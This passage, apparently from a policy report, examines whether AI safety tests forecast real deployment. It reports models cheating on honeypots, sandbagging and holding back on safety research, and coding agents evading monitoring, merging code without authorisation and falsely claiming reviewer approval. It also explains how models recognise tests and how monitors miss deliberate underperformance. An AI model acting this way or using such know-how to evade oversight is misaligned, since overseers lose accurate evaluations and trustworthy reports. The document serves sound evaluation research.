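The line barely affected the older model but cut the newer model's cheating by about four-fifths. The experiment was quick and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believed about the test, so a repeat should also try a line that asks for good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark.

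The 34 percent may itself be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the honeypot in some runs without being told. If it did so in half of them, and recognition always brought the cheating rate down to 7 percent, the rate in the other half would have to be

(34 − 0.5 × 7) ÷ 0.5 = 61%

That would be no better than Fable 5.1, so the apparent improvement between the two models could come entirely from Fable 5.2 recognising the task more often. The calculation can't show whether it does, because nobody has measured how often Fable 5.2 recognised the task unaided.

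peralice's other results point the same way. Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap, and peralice judged that it made false claims and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. A model whose training had made it more honest in general should have done better on both kinds of task. One ordinary task is too few to settle the matter, but comparing obvious traps with ordinary work is a good way to test for the problem, and an institute could do it on a much larger scale.

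AISI's own evidence about the effect comes mainly from reading records. When Järviniemi and colleagues re-ran the July incident, Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued the attack. They think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and they found that such awareness generally led models not to attack. AISI also cited rising evaluation awareness as a reason for caution about its April 2026 sabotage study.

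The size of the resulting error depends on ordinary use as well as on the test. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, then

rate in use − rate in test = (S_test − S_use) × (M_unaware − M_aware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 5 percent of ordinary runs, it will misbehave in 1.4 percent of test runs and 9.6 percent of ordinary ones. If it instead suspects a test in 90 percent of ordinary runs, it will misbehave in 1.9 percent of them, and the test will be a fairly accurate guide to ordinary use.

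A high rate of suspicion in testing is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI found that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal cases. This is a start, but it concerns a different developer's model and a different suspicion.

### When a model thinks nothing is real

A test can overstate misbehaviour if the model suspects a simulation, because a model that thinks its tools and the people it meets are invented may treat a harmful action as harmless. Suspecting an alignment test can have the opposite effect, since it gives the model a reason to behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measure the two suspicions separately. Readers could not tell which way to correct a result if they were told only that the model "knew it was in a test" in 60 percent of runs.

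In AISI's 100 scenarios, most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated, and many records contained both claims at different points. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub's security certificate was genuine, so the site had to be real. In another, it dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation.

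Such wavering makes it hard to separate runs in which the model believed the simulation was real from runs in which it didn't. Hacking tests add a further difficulty, because even real hacking tests often contain simulated parts. A model can therefore reasonably suspect that parts of a test are simulated, and its suspicion doesn't prove that the testers built a poor imitation.

Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. To interpret the attack rate of a model like this, an institute would have to find out how often the model mistakes real results for fabricated ones.

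### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to deal with than ordinary weak elicitation, because a model that underperforms on purpose may keep doing so even when testers give it better tools and more time.

In its December 2025 Trends Report, AISI confirmed that models can subtly underperform on purpose, or sandbag, when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. Earlier research had found that models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still doing well on harmless tasks, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, particularly on complex tasks. So a government can't rely on the argument that models are unable to sandbag. It has to assess their propensity to do so without being told to.

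To look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of its past tests, covering models up to 2025. The monitor found no case of a model reasoning in its chain of thought about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Outside investigations of models released in 2025 also found no signs of sandbagging.

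Finding no cases in 2,700 records would put the true rate below about 0.11 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the records were independent and the monitor would have caught every case. If it would have caught only a fifth of them, the limit rises to about 0.55 percent. The search could only find intentions that a model wrote down, and AISI accepts that models may have been sandbagging in ways its monitors couldn't detect.

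In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had held back on safety research. Although this is different from failing a capability test, a company that used the same tasks to judge Astra's abilities would have underestimated them. OpenAI's monitors missed most of this behaviour, which is a reason to put less weight on AISI's earlier search, because it also relied on an automated monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models are harder to monitor, so finding nothing in a newer model's records will probably be weaker evidence than a similar result was in 2025.

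### What the detection studies found

Sandbagging is hard to detect mainly because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. AISI compared a monitor that reads the model's answers and chain of thought with a deception probe, which is a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

On small models, the probes worked well at every difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. AISI then told a larger model to sandbag on a more complex task that involved using tools, and both methods became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and the detectors, especially the monitors, sometimes flag these as deliberate. AISI also found sandbagging harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform.

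That is worrying because a model skilled at underperforming on purpose would imitate a weaker model. Failing every question about biological weapons while answering everything else perfectly would look suspicious, but a model that made the same mistakes as last year's model would appear no more capable than it.

In December 2025, UK AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. In an auditing game, one team prepares models, some of which hide an ability, and another team tries to identify those models. The researchers used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know the model has the ability, they can check whether a detection method gives the right result.

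After the game, the researchers tried more techniques, with mixed results, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*:

| Technique | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised probes | Look for signs of sandbagging in internal activity | About as good as general deception probes |
| Added noise ("fuzzing") | Disturbs internal activity, which may disrupt the underperformance more than the ability | Some promise, but ambiguous |
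| Sparse autoencoders | Split internal activity into features that people can try to interpret | Found suspicious features, but couldn't reliably avoid false alarms |
| Training against refusals | Trains the model to stop declining requests | Didn't restore the hidden performance |
| Training on other tasks | Trains the model on work where it was not sandbagging | Didn't restore the hidden performance |

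The results for specialised probes suggest that detectors don't improve much when trained on sandbagging itself. This is mildly encouraging, because nobody has a collection of natural examples of sandbagging to use for training.

The newsletter describes this as the first systematic study of remedies for sandbagging, but points out that password-locking is an artificial substitute for sandbagging that arises naturally in training. Natural sandbagging might be harder to find than these results imply, or easier if the model explained its strategy in its chain of thought.

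### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI imitated Claude Code in its 2025 sabotage study. The imitation worked well for everyday tasks but less well for the sabotage scenarios, probably because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is suspicious however convincing the files around it are.

Models can also recognise a test from small traces in its environment. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and had it find out what it could about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this can recognise a test from the name of a testing institute, even if nothing about the task seems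 suspicious.

Institutes can remove such traces, and AISI is working on more realistic simulations. The real internet would be more convincing than any simulation of it, but AISI has restricted access to it since the July incident.

Testers can also build scenarios from real usage, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of its own coding tasks. These scenarios avoid the invented companies and convenient opportunities to misbehave that make many tests recognisable, and they better represent routine work. But when the model does something that wasn't in the original record, the simulator has to make up the result, which can look wrong.

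Testers could also use records of real use to find situations that lead models to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. An institute could cut off such a record just before the agent misbehaved and have a newer model continue from there.

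AISI's re-runs of the July incident used much the same method. The summary given to each model came from a real attack on a person, yet Opus 5.5 still showed signs of suspecting an alignment test. Authentic material doesn't help much if the situation looks like something a tester would invent. As incidents and the tests based on them become better known, later models may also learn to recognise the original incidents.

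In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested". If a company achieved this, evaluation awareness would be harmless, and test designers would not have to make tests that models can't recognise. Testers would still need experiments like peralice's to check that a model behaves consistently. On that small test, Fable 5.2 did worse than its predecessor because its behaviour depended far more on whether it had been told about the benchmark.

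### Further training and internal evidence

More realistic tests help with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only if the model underperforms because it recognises the tests. Training can reveal hidden ability whatever the reason for the underperformance. Rewarding a model for correct answers on a task makes it harder for the model to keep giving wrong ones, so its score should then show any ability it has been hiding.

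In the December 2025 results, training on other tasks failed to bring out the hidden performance. This suggests that testers would have to train on the kind of task they want to measure, which requires correct answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* warns that sandbagging is therefore especially hard to counter on open-ended tasks without clear answers. These include much of AI research, one of the abilities that matters most for loss of control.

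A model that improves after training may already have had the skill, or may have learned it during the training. A sudden jump after a few examples suggests it already had the skill, while slow improvement over thousands suggests ordinary learning. Testers could train a comparable model that they know isn't sandbagging and see whether it improves as quickly. The distinction may not matter much for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because if a little training is enough to produce a dangerous ability, someone who obtains the model's weights could do that training too.

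AISI often can't run these experiments on closed models, so it depends on developers to do the training themselves or to allow it.

Evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it could show that a model recognised a test or was underperforming on purpose. UK AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* found that simple probes were entering use but more advanced methods were not yet mature. A probe can also flag an innocent pattern as suspicious, so testers should check its result with an experiment, for example by seeing whether the model's score rises after training.

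For this reason, Apollo Research argues for deeper access to models' internals. In its October investigation, AISI had the full chain of thought for every model, which many outside testers never see. However, reading a model's internal activity requires further access, which companies have no legal duty to give AISI.

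## How far test results forecast deployment

Even if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, a clean result does not show that people can safely use it millions of times. Any test covers a small sample of possible uses, and that sample may differ from real use in important ways.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome that testers care about. Nobody can measure it for catastrophic loss of control, because there are no outcomes to compare with the scores. Researchers can make that comparison for more common kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI has published one.

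### What a clean test rules out

The formula that limits a model's success rate after n failures in a row also limits its rate of misbehaviour after n clean runs. If the runs are independent and n is large, the highest plausible rate p, at 95 percent confidence, is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a search finds no cases in n independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For AISI's search of 2,700 test records for deliberate underperformance, that limit is 0.11 percent, which would allow about 11,000 cases over ten million uses.

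| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Cases this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,700 | 0.11% | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. If the monitor catches only half of the cases, each limit doubles.

A single failure makes the required test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many runs testers need to show, with 90 percent confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5 percent of the time. They need 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

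A clean test result, meaning one with no harmful responses, can be strong evidence about a common harm but almost worthless for a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set of harmful requests. A model that causes harm 0.5 percent of the time is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that does so 1 percent of the time. If the rates are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one, which should barely change an official's mind. When the safer model's rate is half the other's, even 100,000 clean runs can't double the odds in its favour if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

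Improving a test helps more than making it longer. If a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failure to draw it out multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would give for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But an institute can draw this conclusion only if it knows the two percentages. To learn them, it would have to try the procedure on models it already knows to be dangerous or safe, much as AISI did when it hid abilities in models and tested ways of finding them.

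### Why 475 runs may be worth fewer

Sampling error also affects comparisons between models. In AISI's cheating study, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.141 × 0.859 ÷ 475 + 0.114 × 0.886 ÷ 475) = 0.022

The observed difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.5 to 7. The study therefore can't show which of the two models cheats more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, AISI would need about 2,400 runs of each model.

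In practice, runs of the same task tend to have similar results. A model that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again, so the tenth run adds less information than a first run of a new task. For a test with M tasks and n runs of each,

(standard error)² = variance between tasks ÷ M + variance within tasks ÷ (M × n)

Running each task more times shrinks only the last term. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) reports diminishing returns from extra runs, with up to 40 per task.

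Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of runs on average, but the rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error, but quadrupling the number of runs on the same tasks barely changes it. The 500 runs in the top row give an estimate only as precise as 100 independent runs would.

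If AISI's cheating runs were similarly repetitive, even the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would be uncertain. The margin of error is about 4 points if the runs are independent, and almost 9 if five runs provide only as much information as one independent run. Comparing the models task by task would recover some of the lost precision, since both may cheat on the same tasks.

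Whether repetition matters depends on what the testers want to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Governments usually care about generalized accuracy, because people will use the model on questions that aren't in the test.

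Some published results can't support even these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how developers report zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted challenges on which a model had 30 attempts, and Google gave Gemini 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. None of these counts measures the number of independent runs. If a company reports 0 percent without saying how many runs it did, a reader can't apply the rule of three.

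### What changes in deployment

Even a large and varied test shows only how a system behaves under the test's conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical guarantees for agents that pass audits, but warns that these guarantees depend on "transport assumptions that audits do not test", meaning assumptions that the results carry over to real use.

The mix of tasks alone can change a rate enormously. For a model that meets several kinds of situation,

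rate in use = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + …

Suppose an agent breaks its limits 10 percent of the time when it has no permitted way to finish a task, and 0.01 percent of the time otherwise. In a test where half the tasks are impossible to finish within the limits, it will break them in about 5 percent of runs. If only one in 1,000 real tasks is impossible, the rate in use will be about 0.02 percent. The test rate is about 250 times higher, yet ten million real tasks would still produce about 2,000 violations. The test result would be the same if impossible tasks were common in real use, so nobody could work out the rate in use from the test alone.

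Tests can also miss problems that arise only in real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also notes that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can bypass a model's safety training. A model that refuses a request in a test may therefore have learned to refuse only that wording.

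Customers may connect a model to tools testers never tried, or give it access to accounts and data no test included. Better tools can make a model more capable after its release, which is one reason AISI wrote that its Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast". Safeguards can also restrict a deployed model more than a tested one, since commercial products usually keep the classifiers that AISI often switches off.

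**Length of operation.** A small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking its limits at each step, it has about a 5 percent chance of doing so in a 50-step test and a 99 percent chance over 5,000 steps. The chance per step may also change during a task. In AISI's re-runs of the July incident, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that a real developer was simulated as the task went on.

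A test of one agent can't show how agents affect one another. During the July incident, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so an unusual situation that affects thousands of copies could make many of them fail together. An average failure rate doesn't distinguish between 1,000 separate failures spread over a year and 1,000 in the same hour, although a company might cope with the first and not the second.

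A company may change a model's standing instructions or tools while people are using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, note that updates to the system's instructions complicate this comparison. Still, a single rate measured before release could soon be out of date even though the underlying model is the same.

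Developers often use a model for their own coding and research before releasing it to the public. A test that an institute completes just before release comes too late to forecast what happens during this internal use. Outsiders also rarely see records of what agents do inside the company.

These differences bias tests in different directions. AISI's hacking tests probably overstate how often a typical customer's agent breaks its limits, but a short test in a closed environment may understate the risk from an internal agent that runs for weeks. An institute needs to compare its forecasts with real outcomes to find out how large the errors are.

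### The Tsinghua loss-of-control score

The most direct academic attempt to predict loss of control is *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), by a team led by Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team combined many tests into one score and checked whether models with higher scores failed more often in simulated emergencies.

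They tested 13 models on 13 aspects of behaviour, using 29 tasks. The aspects belong to three factors:

- **Misaligned motive (M)** covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards AI, and sycophancy, which is a tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or safety.
- **Harm-enabling capability (C)** covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
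- **Monitoring evasion (E)** covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

Each aspect gets a score from 0 to 1. The team averages the aspects within each factor and multiplies the three results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The multiplication reflects the idea that a model needs a harmful motive, strong abilities and some way to evade monitoring to be dangerous. A model that could not evade monitoring at all would score zero, whatever its motive and abilities. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These are not probabilities, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17 percent chance of losing control.

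To check the score, the researchers built 20 scenarios with 20 cases each. The scenarios cover agents that alter their own training, attack competing agents, pursue hidden aims or work with other agents to get around restrictions. In one, an agent without access to a database invents a pretext to get another agent's access code. A case counts as a failure if the agent completes the harmful goal and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, doesn't detect it when reviewing the record afterwards.

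The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. When the researchers looked at each model in each scenario separately, the correlation fell to 0.57 across all scenarios and was between 0.51 and 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios. At 0.57, the scores account for about a third of the variation in failure rates. The score is therefore better at identifying which models fail most often overall than at predicting which scenarios a given model will fail.

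Even the higher figure is imprecise because it rests on 13 models. The usual method for calculating a confidence interval converts the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(13 − 3), or 0.32. Converting the interval for z back gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the correlation. The true relationship could be moderate or very strong. Five of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the sample contains less variety than 13 unrelated models would, and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

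The more serious problem is that the outcome being predicted was also a test. The researchers showed that results on one set of artificial tasks predict results on another, but both sets could differ from real use in the same way. For example, a model that readily plays along with an invented villainous role might score high on the short tasks and fail many of the long scenarios, yet behave well when a customer asks it to fix a program.

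The published examples make this explanation plausible, because some of the scenarios push the model towards the harmful goal. In one, an agent that analyses malware has system instructions to hide a copy of the attack code before deleting the original. If the agent does so, the test shows that it obeyed a harmful instruction, which is useful to know but gives little evidence of whether it would hide the code on its own initiative.

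Some correlation between the model's scores and its failure rates is unsurprising, because each scenario combines one aspect from each factor and the researchers predict its failure rate from the scores on those same aspects. The 20 cases in each scenario differ only in surface details, so 400 cases provide much less evidence about new situations than 400 different scenarios would.

Some of the components are questionable too. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks a question when a user's request is ambiguous. A higher rate raises the score for misaligned motive, although a safe agent should often ask for clarification. Averaging the aspects can also hide a missing skill, as it can with RepliBench scores.

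One experiment gives the framework somewhat stronger support. The team trained one of the Qwen models to improve on the aspects of motive where it had scored worst, and its failure rate across the 400 cases fell from 32 to 25 percent. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate further, to 22 percent. The drop after training suggests that the score captures something that matters within these simulations, since changing traits unrelated to the failures should not have helped.

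Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score in simulations and call for more realistic ones. They had little choice, since nobody can ethically cause a real loss of control to check a prediction. But a researcher could score a group of models before release and then compare how often they commit less serious violations in similar commercial work. If higher-scoring models didn't commit more of those violations, there would be little reason to trust the score as a warning of worse ones.

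### OpenAI's check against real conversations

OpenAI has made such a comparison for its own models, using a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off just after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels any misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast rate of that problem for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

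This solves much of the problem with the mix of tasks, because the sample comes from what people actually ask. It also gives the model few clues that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99 to 100 percent of records from traditional evaluations.

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts include a change the team made to the method after the model's release, so they weren't made entirely in advance. The team also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Altogether, it analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

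Forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 replies might correspond to a true rate of 15. Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behavior called "calculator hacking", in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. That was about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

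Across all the forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Anyone who knew last year's rates could get a high correlation by predicting no change.

Williams and colleagues compared their method with a prediction that rates would not change, and found no overall improvement. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for large changes, doing better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these cases, but nobody can identify them until after release. Looking only at these cases also favours the simulation, because a prediction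 of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

A traditional safety test did worse in this check. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that previously led a model to misbehave. In 13 cases, a problem became much more or much less common in the next model. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

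The traditional test was correct in 7 of 13 cases, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25 to 81 percent. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume a model that improves on hard prompts will also behave better in ordinary use. Tests with hard prompts can still be useful for finding out how a model responds to dangerous requests, even if they are poor at forecasting how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

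Most of the largest errors in the simulation came from differences between OpenAI's testing system and the one its customers use. The researchers measured the effect of these differences by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. They estimate that if the two systems had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

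Even a perfect copy would leave another weakness, because the same kind of grader measures both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses half of the deception in each, the two rates will agree, but both will be half the true rate. Good agreement shows that the method can predict what the grader reports, and how useful that is depends on the grader's accuracy. To detect some kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, and it may miss more as that reasoning reveals less.

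### From chat to agents

The forecasts cover single replies in ChatGPT and leave out OpenAI's programming agents, business customers and conversations with attached files. Loss of control is more likely to involve an agent that takes hundreds of actions, each of which changes what it sees next. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems would be too dangerous.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the results of an agent's actions. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a programming agent. In one test, they gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past results and read-only access to online services. A model that tried to tell real records from simulated ones then picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for perfect imitation. When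 the simulator didn't have these resources, the figure was 11.6 percent.

In another test, GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier work and misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This shows that the simulator can reproduce a known model's behaviour, an important step before forecasting a new model's.

Governments generally can't see private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts from public ones. The study used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection researchers gathered from volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Although the data was old, forecasts from it were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates of misbehavior. An institute without access to a company's private data could therefore still get a rough idea of how often a chatbot will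 misbehave.

The method works much worse for the behaviour most relevant to loss of control. For six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. Old chat records contain few long tasks with tools, and a larger sample of those records wouldn't fix that.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that 11 models ranked in almost the same order on WildChat as on Petri, the tool that AISI uses to simulate dangerous situations (the rank correlation was 0.97). One possible explanation is that ordinary bad behaviour and serious misalignment share a cause, in which case an institute could use ordinary bad behaviour, which is frequent, to forecast serious misalignment, which is rare. But Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement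 about refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. An institute could find out more by ranking models only on Petri's most serious scenarios and checking whether the order still matches the one from WildChat.

### Forecasting rarer events

Random samples of conversations are a poor way to find catastrophic behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million, however realistic the sample is.

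One solution is to estimate how close each run came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful response, including queries that haven't produced one yet. The largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extend the trend beyond their sample. They report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, including for power-seeking actions. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so a new tool or a new kind of task could break the trend.

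Another approach, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, is to test risky situations more heavily and then correct for having done so. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives an agent a serious opportunity to escape its limits, and the agent takes it 1 percent of the time. The overall rate is one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about ten such opportunities and would probably produce no violation. If testers instead ran 10,000 tasks that all contained the opportunity, they would expect about 100 violations. They could then multiply the measured rate by the share of such tasks in real use:

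0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

This would make AISI's deliberately difficult scenarios much more useful as forecasts. The institute could measure how often a model breaks its limits in a risky situation, and the developer could report how often its customers or staff put agents in one. A forecast would need both numbers. It would still miss risky situations nobody thought to look for, and the constructed scenarios would have to closely resemble the real situations.

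Testers may struggle to find realistic examples of rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing them and finds that no earlier training method beats the simple approach of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on the examples. If the behaviour happens once in a million responses, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million samples.

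Field tests could supply some of the missing information about how people respond. The US government's ARIA programme combines model tests and deliberate attacks with trials involving human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In August, NIST (2026) also proposed TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of many kinds of AI system, including agents. For loss of control, such trials could show whether staff notice a misbehaving agent and know how to stop it, which a test of the model alone can't show.

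| Approach | What it forecasts | What researchers have compared it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Rates of known misbehaviour | Real ChatGPT conversations | Misses rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Public conversations (Sheahan and Carroll) | The same rates, without private data | Real ChatGPT conversations | Large errors for agent-related behaviour |
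| Trend in the riskiest queries (Jones and colleagues) | Rare behaviour at larger scale | Larger sets of queries | Assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones |
| Loss-of-control score (Huang and colleagues) | Which models fail most | Simulated emergencies | No comparison with real use |

Institutes could build on these methods by registering forecasts before a model's release. A useful forecast would define an event, such as an agent using an account without authorisation, and give a range for its rate per 100,000 tasks. It would also specify the monitor and the kinds of use that count. After release, the developer would run that monitor on a random sample of real work and report how many tasks it checked and how many cases it found. The institute should then check whether its forecast was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would stay the same, because otherwise the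 forecast adds little.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If an institute predicts many violations and the company responds by restricting the agent's access, a low violation rate in deployment doesn't show that the institute was wrong. To compare predictions with results, the institute would need to make a new forecast for the deployed version, or the company would need to keep some comparable low-risk work under the old conditions.

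OpenAI now collects some of the data needed to check such forecasts. In September 2026, it said that it monitors all tool-using work in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, as it already did inside the company. Its simulation of coding tasks had suggested that Astra would receive about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could test that forecast by publishing the number of flags per 100,000 comparable tasks for both models. The EU AI Office could demand these figures, but AISI could only request them.
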